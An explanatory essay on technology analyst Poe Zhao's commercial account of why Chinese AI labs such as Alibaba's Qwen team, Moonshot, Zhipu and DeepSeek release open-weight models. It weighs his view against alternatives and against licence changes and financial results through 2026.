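# Poe Zhao on why Chinese AI labs release open-weight models

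## Who Poe Zhao is and what an open-weight release involves

Poe Zhao is a Beijing-based technology analyst who writes in Chinese and English about the Chinese technology industry. One of his subjects is why many Chinese AI labs release large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, as open-weight models. This means anyone can download a model's weights, or parameters, which are the numerical values it acquires in training. Alibaba's Qwen team, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) all release models this way. Their main American rivals, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep their leading models closed, so outsiders can use them only through the owner's app or paid service.

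Zhao thinks Chinese AI labs release open-weight models for commercial reasons. In his view, cloud companies such as Alibaba use free models to win customers for their computing services, and startups use them to attract developers.

### Zhao's publications and his statements on open models

Zhao founded Dailyio, which publishes in Chinese, and Hello China Tech, an English-language newsletter. According to the biography printed with his essay *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races* (2026), he aims to map how Chinese AI, robotics, semiconductors and electric vehicles "scale in practice", from policy design and state capital to supply chains and market adoption. He is an observer of companies and industrial policy, not a machine-learning researcher. In September and October 2025 alone, Zhao (2025) published newsletter posts on Tencent's AI app, Alibaba's $53 billion spending plan,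 a chipmaker's stock market listing, humanoid robots and the troubles of the carmaker NIO. The *Hello China Tech* entry in Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists 62 issues, some for paying subscribers only. It gives the writer's name as Saipo Zhao and includes a note from him pointing readers to his newer account as Poe Zhao.

Zhao's documented statements on open models are few and short. The longest is in an essay that the online magazine AI Frontiers published on 12 February 2026, which compares how Chinese and American startups raise money and find customers. Zhao mentions open models once, remarking that Chinese companies adapt them to solve immediate problems instead of waiting for better ones. This remark is about the buyers of AI, and Zhao does not explain in the essay why labs release the models.

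He addressed those reasons directly in comments to CNN at about the same time. John Liu's analysis for the network, *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, quotes two sentences from him, one about how open models lower costs for developers and businesses and the other about what cloud providers and startups gain by releasing them.

Hello China Tech has also covered the subject. The show notes of the *Hello China Tech Podcast* (2025) recommend a post called *China's AI Playbook: How State Power and Open Source Are Forging a New Order*, with a one-line description that mentions Beijing's pursuit of technological sovereignty. Another post, *DeepSeek: Blueprint, Not Breach* (1 October 2025), has a subtitle about a programming language and the chipmaker Nvidia. These titles and short descriptions are poor evidence of why Zhao thinks labs give models away.

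The podcast notes also need to be read with care, because their wording may not be Zhao's own. Two hosts, Alex Chen and Marcus Thompson, present the episodes, and the notes link to a statement on the production team's use of generative AI. The notes do reflect an interest that runs through his work. Those for 18 August 2025 are more favourable to companies that build AI into platforms they already own, as Tencent does with WeChat, than to companies that spend heavily to win users for a separate app. Zhao's recorded view on why labs release their weights consists of the two sentences in CNN, and the essay provides the economic background.

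### What a lab hands over and what it keeps

A language model is a very large set of numbers and a fairly short program that combines them with the text a user types. The program works on tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the program and gradually adjusts the numbers until the model predicts the next token well. The numbers stay fixed after training. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Each request takes far less computing power than training did, but a popular service handles a great many requests.

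In an open-weight release, the lab uploads the model's weights, a file of numbers, usually to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. It also publishes the code needed to run the model, a licence and often a technical report on the model's design and training method. The lab normally keeps private the training data and much of the software used to prepare it and train the model. A developer who downloads the weights can therefore use and alter the model, but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what text it was trained on.

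For this reason, the term "open source", which Zhao and many journalists use, is contested. An Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026) uses it loosely, for AI whose developers make "key components" available to examine, modify and build upon. The Open Source Initiative, which has long set the definition of open-source software, asks for more. Its first AI standard, issued in October 2024, has three requirements, according to the Chinese policy brief *开源大模型DeepSeek 实现三个“首次”* (2025) ("The open-source model DeepSeek achieves three 'firsts'"): complete code for training and running the model, public parameters, and disclosure of where the training data came from and how the developer processed it. These requirements are meant to let others reproduce the model. A typical open-weight release meets the requirement on parameters but falls short on data.

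Open-weight releases also differ in their licences. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, compared the Chinese releases of July 2025. Qwen used the Apache 2 licence and Z.ai used the MIT licence, both standard licences that allow commercial use and modification with few conditions. Moonshot wrote its own variant of the MIT licence for Kimi K2, and that variant did not meet the Open Source Initiative's rules.

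A year later Moonshot tightened its terms for Kimi K3. Any business that sells access to models as a service must now sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over twelve consecutive months. The clause exempts small firms and companies that run the model for their own purposes, but it covers large hosting companies, which could otherwise compete with Moonshot by selling a model that Moonshot paid to train. Willison noted that Moonshot consistently calls K3 "open weight" and does not claim that it is open source.

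### Downloading a model compared with renting one

Developers usually use a closed model in software through an API, a paid connection to a model that runs on someone else's computers. A developer opens an account, receives a digital key and writes a program that sends text to the provider. The provider runs the model, returns the answer and charges by the token. Willison (2026) gives the price of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's newer model, as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A request with 10,000 input tokens, roughly a long report, and 1,000 output tokens would cost three cents.

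The customer needs no special hardware and can start within minutes, but the provider keeps control. Its computers receive the customer's text, and it decides which version of the model to run, when to retire it, what to charge and whom to serve. Some closed providers let customers adjust a model for a fee, but the adjusted version stays on the provider's machines.

A developer who starts from open weights downloads the file and runs inference on computers powerful enough to hold the model. The developer pays for chips, electricity and the staff to keep the system running, but doesn't pay the lab per token. Confidential text can stay inside the company, and the model keeps working even if the lab raises its prices, withdraws the product or goes out of business.

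The developer can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on examples of a particular task, such as a company's past exchanges with customers. The developer may keep the resulting derivative model private or publish it. According to an article that AI News (2025) republished, Rokid, a Chinese maker of smart glasses, hosts its own fine-tuned version of Qwen, which can identify objects in view of the glasses' camera, give directions and draft messages. A very small version of Qwen can run on a phone when the internet connection drops.

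A model's size limits who can run it. Willison ran versions of two mid-sized Chinese models, with 30 billion and 106 billion parameters, on a laptop. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the file is about 1.4 terabytes, and an operator has to keep all of it in memory that a cluster of expensive chips can read quickly. Some designs reduce the computation needed for inference. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, an arrangement called a mixture of experts. This doesn't save much memory, because the next token may use different parameters. Developers therefore modify smaller models most. In Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026), the Qwen model with the most derivatives is Qwen 1.5-0.5B, which has only half a billion parameters.

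Developers who want to use a very large open-weight model without buying the hardware can rent it from a hosting company, which downloads the weights and sells access through its own API. This feels much like using a closed model, except that several hosts can offer the same model and compete on price, and customers can switch hosts without changing models.

### How a lab can earn from a model it gives away

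The most direct source of income is hosting. Most developers don't want to run a cluster of chips, and the lab that built a model is an obvious place to rent it. Demand can be large. Within days of launching K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because, as Scientific American reported, users had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Moonshot also gave itself a head start over other hosts by offering K3 through its own website and API eleven days before the date it had promised for the weights.

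Alibaba has another reason to welcome users who never pay for Qwen itself, because it owns one of China's largest cloud businesses. A company that adopts Qwen needs computers to run it on, and Alibaba can rent it those computers by the hour and sell it storage, security and technical support. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes open source at Alibaba as "an ecosystem and infrastructure strategy". DeepSeek and Moonshot have no comparable cloud business, so this reason applies to them weakly if at all.

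Labs can also sell services. A bank or a factory may want a supplier to adapt a model to its own records, connect it to its existing software, and take responsibility for the result. Zhao's essay describes Chinese startups selling these services together to institutions.

Finally, a lab can give away some models and charge for better ones. Alibaba released the weights of two smaller Qwen3.6 models and kept the stronger Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max closed, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. The free models work partly as samples, since developers who have learned to build on Qwen can switch to the paid models with little effort.

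None of this guarantees a profit. In the summer of 2026, the newsletter China AI Dispatch asked what investors in a Hong Kong listing of Moonshot would be buying, given that anyone can download K3.

### Releases from 2023 to 2026

Chinese labs did not invent the practice. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, had released its Llama models earlier in 2023 when Alibaba released its first open Qwen model that August. A Reuters report, listed in EncycloReader's copy of Wikipedia's article on Qwen, presented Alibaba's model as a challenger to Llama 2. By September 2024, Alibaba had released more than 100 models in a single announcement.

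DeepSeek drew the world's attention to these releases on 20 January 2025, when it published R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Within a week, the company's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia had lost more than $600 billion in market value, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Open releases then rose clearly from February to July 2025, when the Chinese companies Baidu and Moonshot both turned from mainly closed models to open ones, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026). But Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) points out that Alibaba was developing its Qwen models long before R1, which makes it harder to say that DeepSeek started the trend.

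Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, as Willison wrote that day in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (2026). Fortune (2026) called K3 the largest open-weight model ever released. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn, again through its API first, and promised the full weights for 4 November 2026.

### How close the open models have come

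In February 2026, Zhao estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind the leading American models. Some of the people building them were more pessimistic. At a meeting in Beijing the month before, Justin Lin, then technical lead of Qwen, said a Chinese company had less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years, and Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, said the gap might be widening.

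Kimi K3 narrowed the gap with closed models. At its launch in July, it performed close to Anthropic's Fable 5, which Fortune described as perhaps the most powerful model then available to the public. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington. Less than three weeks later, Alibaba said its Qwen3.8-Max slightly outperformed K3 on key benchmarks, according to Fortune's *Alibaba says its latest Qwen AI model beats Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026). On Moonshot's benchmarks, K3.1 Pro is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ahead on a few tests and slightly behind on others. Both American companies have since released stronger models, so the best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones.

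According to early reports, K3 matched the leading American systems at a fraction of their cost. K3.1 Pro, when bought from Moonshot, now costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

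## Why Zhao thinks the labs give their models away

Zhao told CNN that cloud providers such as Alibaba "use open models to drive cloud adoption", while startups "use openness to build developer ecosystems quickly". In the remarks Liu quotes, he doesn't explain how a release leads to a sale, but executives at several of the labs have described it.

### Alibaba and the sale of cloud services

Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, linked open models to cloud sales in June 2025. He said open source "will drive demand for AI", and so for the computers needed to train and run models.

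Tsai returned to the subject at a Dubai conference in February 2026, where he said companies that only develop models struggle to make money from open ones, according to Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026). He thought companies like Alibaba and Google, which also own cloud computers and applications, were better placed. This is close to Zhao's distinction between cloud providers and startups, though Tsai was also promoting his own company.

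Alibaba releases Qwen in many sizes, so a developer can start with a small model on a laptop and may later need to rent computers to run a large one. According to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), Alibaba markets Qwen to businesses as an "AI operating system" that can support many different tools, offers to adapt the models to a client's systems, and names HP and AstraZeneca as customers. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the basis for its main language model, which may also bring Alibaba cloud-computing customers from elsewhere in Southeast Asia.

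The weak point is that Qwen's users can run the model on a competitor's cloud and pay Alibaba nothing. Alibaba's first open models came with some protection against this. Their licence required any company with more than 100 million monthly users to get Alibaba's permission, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's cloud computing unit debuts two open-source AI language models*. Qwen3 has no such condition. Alibaba now has to win the hosting business on price and service. That is easier in China, where it is the largest cloud provider, than in countries where most companies already rent from Amazon or Microsoft.

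### Startups and their developer ecosystems

In March 2024, when Moonshot's models were still closed, its founder, Yang Zhilin, said that releasing a leading model would probably be irrational and that companies that had fallen behind might do it to "stir things up". But by August 2025 Moonshot had released Kimi K2, and Yang said that publishing the weights did not improve the model itself but helped the company find more customers. He gave the example of a startup that trains K2 further to make a legal assistant. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, a paper by Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) from the Indian think tank Takshashila, quotes both interviews.

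An American company has since done almost exactly this. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers and has OpenAI as an investor, built its first in-house model by training Kimi K3 further, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Open, Application-Focused AI Framework Is Winning Over Global Enterprises*. The coding company Cursor built a model on Kimi K2.5. Such companies spend their own money improving and promoting a Chinese lab's model, and their engineers learn to work with it.

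But users who run the model themselves don't pay the lab for each token, so the lab has to earn its money from other customers or services. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, told investors that customers who had planned to run Zhipu's models on their own servers were gradually switching to its paid API, DigitalToday reports. This is good evidence for Zhao's explanation, since the free model attracted customers who later paid. But Zhang also said Zhipu no longer needed open source to become known abroad. A lab that releases its weights mainly to get noticed has less reason to continue once it is well known.

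Zhao's explanation fits DeepSeek less well. The company has reportedly installed models on site for Chinese public-sector clients, and by March 2025 at least 72 local government agencies were using adapted versions, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Anyone can download the weights, so these installations don't show how much DeepSeek earned. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that open source was "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and that contributing to it earned the company respect. Founders often describe their motives generously, but Liang may have meant it, because his hedge fund, High-Flyer, funds DeepSeek.

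### The economic argument in Zhao's essay

In his AI Frontiers essay, Zhao argues that Chinese AI startups behave differently from American ones because they have less money to spend and their customers pay less. American AI startups raised about $109.1 billion from private investors in 2024, while Chinese startups raised about $9.3 billion. Foreign investors were once an important source of money for Chinese technology companies, but by 2025 they provided only 10 percent of tech startups' funding.

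Zhao concludes that the state makes up only part of the difference. A national investment fund has registered capital of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), and some local governments cover up to 80 percent of a company's cloud computing costs. But such state investment funds have historically paid out only about half of what they promised, according to Georgetown University research he cites.

China's largest technology companies have much more money than its startups. Alibaba plans to spend 380 billion yuan over three years, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, spent an estimated $21 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. A shortage of money may help explain why startups release open models, but it is a poor explanation of why Alibaba does.

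The essay's customer figures cover both large and small companies. Zhao puts 2024 software spending at $368.5 billion in the United States and $61.8 billion in China. That is about $2,284 per American worker and $84 per Chinese worker, a ratio of 27 to 1. China's lower wages and large number of farm and factory workers explain some of the difference, so the ratio overstates how reluctant a typical Chinese office is to buy software.

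Chinese consumers expect chatbots to be free, whereas ChatGPT Plus launched at $20 a month. Baidu charged for its Ernie chatbot before making it free in April 2025, and ByteDance's Doubao has always been free. Zhao writes that these companies use free apps to attract users and earn money from advertising, cloud services and selling API access to businesses.

Low prices also affect how labs design their models. Zhao's example is DeepSeek-V3, whose mixture-of-experts design uses about 5.5 percent of its parameters for each token. He treats this as a business decision, because a lab with cheaper models can sell to more customers. DeepSeek's later V4-Pro uses about 3 percent, or 49 billion of 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Willison (2026) in *DeepSeek V4*.

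### Why a free model need not be an open one

These figures help explain why Chinese companies make cheap models and free apps. They don't explain why a company would publish its weights, and Zhao doesn't claim in the essay that they do. ByteDance, for example, lets anyone use Doubao for free but keeps its leading models closed. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), a Bloomberg columnist, writes that ByteDance has always kept its models closed, though Meinhardt and colleagues include it among the Chinese companies that pursue open models. Baidu made its chatbot free in April 2025 but did not release the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models until June. Moonshot publishes weights but charges for its API.

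Other writers connect scarce capital to open models more directly than Zhao does. Liu writes that shortages of chips and capital, together with China's distinctive technology industry, encouraged companies to release open models. Fortune (2026) similarly describes Chinese companies as responding to tight capital by "leaning hard into open-source". Yet ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* gives scarce capital as the reason Alibaba and Z.ai have kept some newer models closed. It argues that labs without American-sized investments need paying customers, and that closed models are easier to charge for. Since a shortage of capital can lead a lab to either open or close its models, it can't fully explain why labs release them.

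Whether a lab gives its models away depends partly on its position in the market. A lab that is behind its competitors and little known abroad may sell few subscriptions to a closed model, so it loses little by giving the model away. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, has said that Chinese companies "cannot win on a closed-source basis". ByteDance has less need to attract attention this way, because it already reaches a huge audience through its own apps.

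Some customers also want the weights themselves, for example to keep confidential records on their own computers. AI Proem's *Has China Gone All In on Open-Source, Open-Weight, and Why?* describes a Morgan Stanley survey in which 83 percent of businesses preferred open models because they could modify them and run them privately. Only 21 percent said they would pay extra for closed ones.

Competition between labs strengthens both reasons. After DeepSeek released R1 under a licence with few restrictions, other labs found it harder to charge for closed models of similar quality. Meinhardt and colleagues write that successful open releases put pressure on other developers to follow, such as Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models.

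A lab in this position still has to recover the cost of training. DeepSeek reported spending $294,000 to train R1, but that excludes the cost of V3, the model it started from. Kotasthane and colleagues cite an estimate of about $200 million for training a leading open-weight model in 2026. At that cost, a startup needs substantial sales of API access or other services to justify a free release. Scarce capital therefore leads a lab to release open weights only when it would earn little by keeping its model closed and has something else to sell to the people who download it.

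### Other explanations

Jenny Xiao, a partner at the venture capital firm Leonis Capital, told CNN that Chinese labs had "no other choice" because neither consumers nor businesses in China pay for software. Her claim is consistent with Zhao's spending figures. Like them, it doesn't fully explain why the labs publish their weights, because a company can offer a free product without doing so.

Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, sees open models partly as insurance against American sanctions. If Washington sanctioned a Chinese lab, he said, others could still use products based on the models it had already released. Downloads would not replace the lab's lost income, but they give some protection to foreign developers who worry about relying on a Chinese supplier. Su's point supports Zhao's claim that openness helps startups attract developers.

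#### Shortage of computing power

A lab that can't get enough chips to serve a growing number of users can let other companies run its model. American export controls have restricted Chinese access to the best chips since 2022. Moonshot ran short when it launched K3. DeepSeek has also run short, and said a lack of high-end computing severely limited its V4 Pro service, according to Index.vn.

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, said in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing weights lets a lab "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have built. He thinks the compute shortage makes open releases more attractive but does not fully explain them.

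Kotasthane and colleagues reject the shortage as a main cause. They point to reports of unused computing capacity at Chinese cloud companies and note that Alibaba, which has the most computing power of any Chinese cloud provider, also releases the most open models. Meta released Llama without facing export controls. The examples of Alibaba and Meta are persuasive evidence against the shortage as a general explanation. The reports of unused capacity are less persuasive, because older chips sitting idle in one company's data centre may not help a startup trying to run an enormous model.

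For Moonshot and DeepSeek, the shortage adds to Zhao's explanation, because outside hosts can offer a model to developers the lab could not serve itself. Moonshot also requires large hosts of K3 to sign separate agreements, which give it a chance to earn money from their hosting.

#### Research culture and recruitment

In Interconnected's *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*, technology investor Kevin Xu gives more weight to researchers' habits. Academic researchers normally share their work, and Xu argues that Chinese universities and AI companies have unusually close ties. Zhejiang University, where Liang studied, requires researchers who want to advance to spend time at companies it has invested in. An open lab can offer such researchers an industry salary and still let them publish.

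Xu draws on Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica, who argues that sharing saves work. American labs solve many of the same problems separately, while Chinese labs can build on one another's models and tools. DeepSeek, for example, made some smaller versions of R1 by training Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's output. But a lab can use its competitors' open models without releasing its own, so this argument better explains how openness benefits Chinese labs as a group than why any one of them releases its models.

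The argument about recruitment does apply to individual labs, and it competes with Zhao's explanation. A lab that publishes weights to attract researchers or earn their respect might do so even if the release brought in no customers. That matches Liang's account of DeepSeek. But Xu also gives a commercial reason. He writes that trailing companies have long used open source to catch up and weaken the leader's advantage, as Meta did with Llama. Most labs probably have both motives, and their public statements don't show which matters more.

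#### Government support

The Chinese government has encouraged open-source technology since at least its 2017 AI plan. Meinhardt and colleagues find that it has mostly supported open models by training engineers and creating favourable conditions, and has rarely subsidised their developers directly. DeepSeek appears to have succeeded with little or no state help. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a government meeting only after DeepSeek's V3 had attracted wide attention.

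Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, concludes in Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* that companies probably chose open models themselves, to catch up with American competitors and gain users quickly. The government adopted the idea later and included open models in its "AI+" plan, approved in July 2025. ChinaTalk adds that official praise for open source has not brought much money. This order of events favours Zhao's commercial explanation over the view that Beijing directed the labs.

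Beijing could still stop the releases. Kotasthane and colleagues cite a July 2026 Financial Times report that regulators led by the Ministry of Commerce were consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu on whether foreigners should still be able to download Chinese models freely. A restriction would make it harder for startups to attract developers abroad, even if the labs still wanted to publish their weights.

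## Whether free models pay, and the closed releases of 2026

In his February 2026 essay, Zhao named four signs that would show over the next 6 to 12 months whether Chinese AI startups' strategies were working: the price of inference, the mix of consumer and business revenue, contract renewals and expansions, and overseas revenue from consumer products. He didn't propose them as a test of open-weight releases, but they help show whether a lab that gives a model away is earning the money it needs from something else.

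Zhipu and MiniMax, two startups that listed in Hong Kong in January, published half-year results in August. MiniMax sells access to language and video models and runs consumer apps such as Talkie, an AI companion. Alibaba's results for July to September are relevant to Zhao's claim that cloud providers use open models to sell computing.

### Prices and the mix of revenue

Zhao reasoned that if the labs' efficiency gains were real, the cost of a useful task would fall steadily, and that API discounts and business contracts would reflect this. *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (李, 2026) reports that Zhipu cut its inference cost per token by about 80 percent in the first half of the year. Yet its average API price roughly doubled, and customers' token use still grew more than fortyfold. Zhipu did not pass the savings on to customers, and the gross margin on its API business rose from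 slightly below zero to 24.6 percent.

MiniMax charged the same for its M3 model as for the weaker M2 series. Its founder, Yan Junjie, said the next version should cut inference costs to about a third of M3's at launch and that price cuts would follow, according to 第一财经's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026). In China, Alibaba charges 12 yuan per million input tokens for Qwen3.8-Max, a larger class of model than Qwen3.6-Plus, which started at 2 yuan.

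The cost of a task depends on more than these prices. A better model may finish a job in fewer attempts, but AI agents, which work through a job in many steps, use far more tokens than chatbots. The coverage of the three companies' results doesn't include the cost per completed task or the terms of business contracts, so Zhao's first sign has been only partly checked.

The revenue mix changed much more clearly. Zhao expected shifts between consumer and business revenue to show which way of selling was growing. API and related platform sales made up 86.5 percent of Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 15.2 percent a year earlier, while its income from installing general-purpose models on customers' own computers fell by more than half. At MiniMax, sales to businesses and developers rose from 30.3 to 63.4 percent of revenue (卜, 2026, *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*).

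This supports Zhao's idea that startups can benefit from attracting developers, but it fits less well with his essay's contrast between Chinese startups, which sell institutions a package of services, and American ones, which sell access to a model. Zhipu now earns most of its money by selling access to its models. The reported figures don't separate sales of open models from sales of closed ones, so they can't show how many customers came because of a free download.

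Alibaba's figures have the same gap. Its cloud and computing services took in 60.97 billion yuan in the September quarter, almost fourteen times the 4.44 billion yuan from its AI labs and applications, according to 证券时报's *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (2026). At that ratio, a free model that brings in even a modest number of cloud customers could be worth more to Alibaba than selling the model. But some of the cloud growth may come from other companies' models. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, said that Moonshot gets all its computing power from Alibaba.

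### Renewals, overseas sales and losses

Renewal and expansion rates would separate customers who keep using a model from those who only try it. Coverage of the three companies' results gives no renewal rates. The closest figure for Zhipu is a 98-fold rise since January in daily use by its ten largest customers, but these may not be the same ten companies as in January. 财经网's *MiniMax B 端收入增7倍 公司半年收入达去年全年1.5倍* (2026), which relays MiniMax's own account, mentions existing customers using M3 for more purposes but gives no rate.

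Alibaba's recurring cloud revenue from outside customers, which excludes sales of computing equipment, grew 67 percent, according to Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* (2026). This growth is more encouraging than a rise in one-off sales, but the figure includes revenue from both new and existing customers.

The startups' annual run rates don't settle the question either. AIX财经's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) explains that the $1.6 billion Zhipu reported for August is that month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Zhipu's revenue that month was nearly as much as in the first half of the year. A run rate shows how fast sales are growing, but it is accurate only if every customer stays.

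Zhao's last sign was overseas revenue from consumer products, which would show whether Chinese apps could keep growing abroad. MiniMax's revenue outside mainland China more than tripled, from $21.9 million to $70.8 million. But all its consumer products earned only $42.6 million, so at least $28 million of the overseas revenue came from businesses and developers. MiniMax is therefore growing abroad partly by selling model access, not just through the consumer products Zhao had in mind. Its mainland revenue grew even faster, to more than five times the previous year's level, which suggests that Chinese customers will pay for some kinds of AI. The coverage gives no overseas figures for Zhipu or Alibaba's cloud business.

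Neither startup is close to a profit. Zhipu spent 2.13 billion yuan on research in the half-year, more than twice its revenue, and its adjusted net loss widened from 1.75 billion to 1.96 billion yuan. MiniMax's adjusted loss more than doubled to $293 million. Both now earn a gross profit, but it covers only a small part of the cost of developing new models.

The shortage of capital that Zhao described in February has eased for the best-known labs, at least for now. Zhipu sold about HK$31.4 billion of new shares in July, roughly seven times what it raised in its January listing. DeepSeek, which had long relied on its founder's hedge fund, has raised about 50 billion yuan, including 20 billion from the founder himself, according to ChinaTalk.

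Alibaba is better placed. Its cloud business made an operating profit, before interest, tax and amortisation, of 14.5 percent of revenue. But Alibaba is spending heavily on data centres, and the group's free cash flow for the quarter was minus 34.5 billion yuan, according to 陈 (2026) in *阿里最新财报*.

### Lin Junyang's departure and the closed models

Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), Qwen's technical lead, resigned on 3 March 2026, the day after his team published four small Qwen3.5 models. TechNode (2026) reported that Alibaba was reorganising the lab that develops Qwen. Yu Bowen, who led the later stages of Qwen's training, left the same day, according to Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* (2026).

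Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, met the staff the next day. He apologised for poor communication about limits on computing resources but insisted that Qwen had always been his first priority, according to Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?*. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the company soon reaffirmed its open-source strategy. Lin's exit is weak evidence of a change in that strategy. Alibaba gave no official explanation at the time, and a dispute over computing resources or the reorganisation could have led him to leave regardless of the company's plans for its weights.

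The releases that followed are better evidence. Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only through its cloud, and Z.ai kept GLM-5-Turbo closed. According to Qwen's release log, Alibaba released an open-weight Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters in February, but the largest open-weight Qwen3.6 model it released in April had 35 billion.

ChinaTalk attributed these closures to the labs' need for income. It granted that small open models could help a lab find customers abroad, but said they would not pay for giant data centres. It expected open releases to continue mainly from labs seeking attention with models slightly behind China's best.

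Alibaba needs to sell cloud services to bring in income. The company wants $100 billion in annual cloud revenue within five years, and it planned to distribute Qwen3.6-Plus through Wukong, its agent platform for businesses, according to AI Central (2026). Rival clouds can't host a closed Qwen model, so its inference revenue goes to Alibaba. Zhao says Alibaba releases open models to win more cloud customers, but that goal can also justify keeping its best model closed.

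### Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 and their licences

ChinaTalk's forecast proved wrong that summer, when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. The model was one of China's strongest, so Moonshot was not a trailing lab giving away a product it couldn't sell.

Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 within days of K3's launch, without releasing any weights. It began selling API access on 3 August and promised the weights for the following week, according to 祝 (2026), *阿里正式发布Qwen3.8 其中最大尺寸模型Qwen3.8-Max预计下周开源*. It released them on 12 August, the first time it had published the weights of a model in its top line, Max. The timing suggests that Moonshot's release put pressure on Alibaba, though the company has not said so.

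The downloadable model has 2.4 trillion parameters but lacks some features of Qwen3.8-Max, the paid version on Alibaba's own service. According to Qwen's description, the downloadable model handles only text, and users can't turn off the reasoning it writes before each answer. Qwen3.8-Max also accepts images, can answer without that reasoning and comes with built-in tools. A company that wants those features has a reason to pay Alibaba even though the weights are free.

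Alibaba also changed the licence. A business that sells access to the model as a service, or uses it in an AI work assistant, reportedly needs a separate licence if its total revenue exceeds $50 million over twelve consecutive months. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model released two days later, has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. The conditions on the larger model protect two things Alibaba sells, its cloud services and its work assistant, QwenWork.

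Moonshot's licence for K3 has a similar purpose. It requires large hosts to sign separate agreements, under which Moonshot can take up to 30 percent of revenue, according to Forkast, which cites Reuters. The earlier K2.5 licence only required very large users to display the model's name prominently, according to BestHub. MiniMax's licence for M2.7 is stricter, requiring written permission for any commercial use, while DeepSeek still charges no royalties.

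### Moonshot's shortage of computing power

Three days after launching K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Once a lab's chips are fully used, another subscriber brings in a fee but slows the service for everyone else. To grow, Moonshot has to get more chips, make inference more efficient or raise its prices.

Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so these customers could get K3 only from Moonshot. Their demand shows that people will pay for a model they expect to become free to download. It doesn't show that publishing the weights creates demand, although Moonshot's earlier open models had helped make the company well known.

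The shortage also reduces what Moonshot loses by publishing the weights, because outside hosts can serve the customers it has to turn away and may owe it a share of their revenue. At the maximum rate, $10 million of K3 sales by a large host would bring Moonshot $3 million, and Moonshot would not have to supply any chips. This advantage would shrink if Moonshot had enough computing power to serve everyone itself, because outside hosts would then compete with it for customers.

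Schneider is less optimistic in ChinaTalk's discussion. He argues that a lab needs enough computing power to deploy its models as well as train them. Without it, he thinks Moonshot can keep following the American leaders but will struggle to earn as they do. The halt to subscriptions supports his argument.

### Whether selective release fits Zhao's explanation

Zhao's known statements on open models all predate Lin's departure and the releases that followed, so any account of how he would explain them is inference. He told CNN what companies gain from openness, but did not predict that they would publish every model or that they would later stop.

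If labs release weights to find customers, they have no reason to give away more than that requires. Keeping Qwen3.6-Plus closed while releasing smaller models fits this motive, as does charging large hosts for K3. The licences are better evidence, because they restrict the companies most likely to take hosting revenue from the lab but not most developers. A lab that published its weights purely on principle would have little need for such terms.

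Alibaba is a poor fit for a simpler version of the argument, in which labs open their models until they have an ecosystem and then close them. By August, developers had made more than 300,000 derivative models from Qwen, by Alibaba's count, and the company still released its largest model yet at that point. Competition from Moonshot explains this better than the size of Qwen's ecosystem does. Developers can easily switch to a rival's open model, so an established lab may have to keep releasing strong models to retain them.

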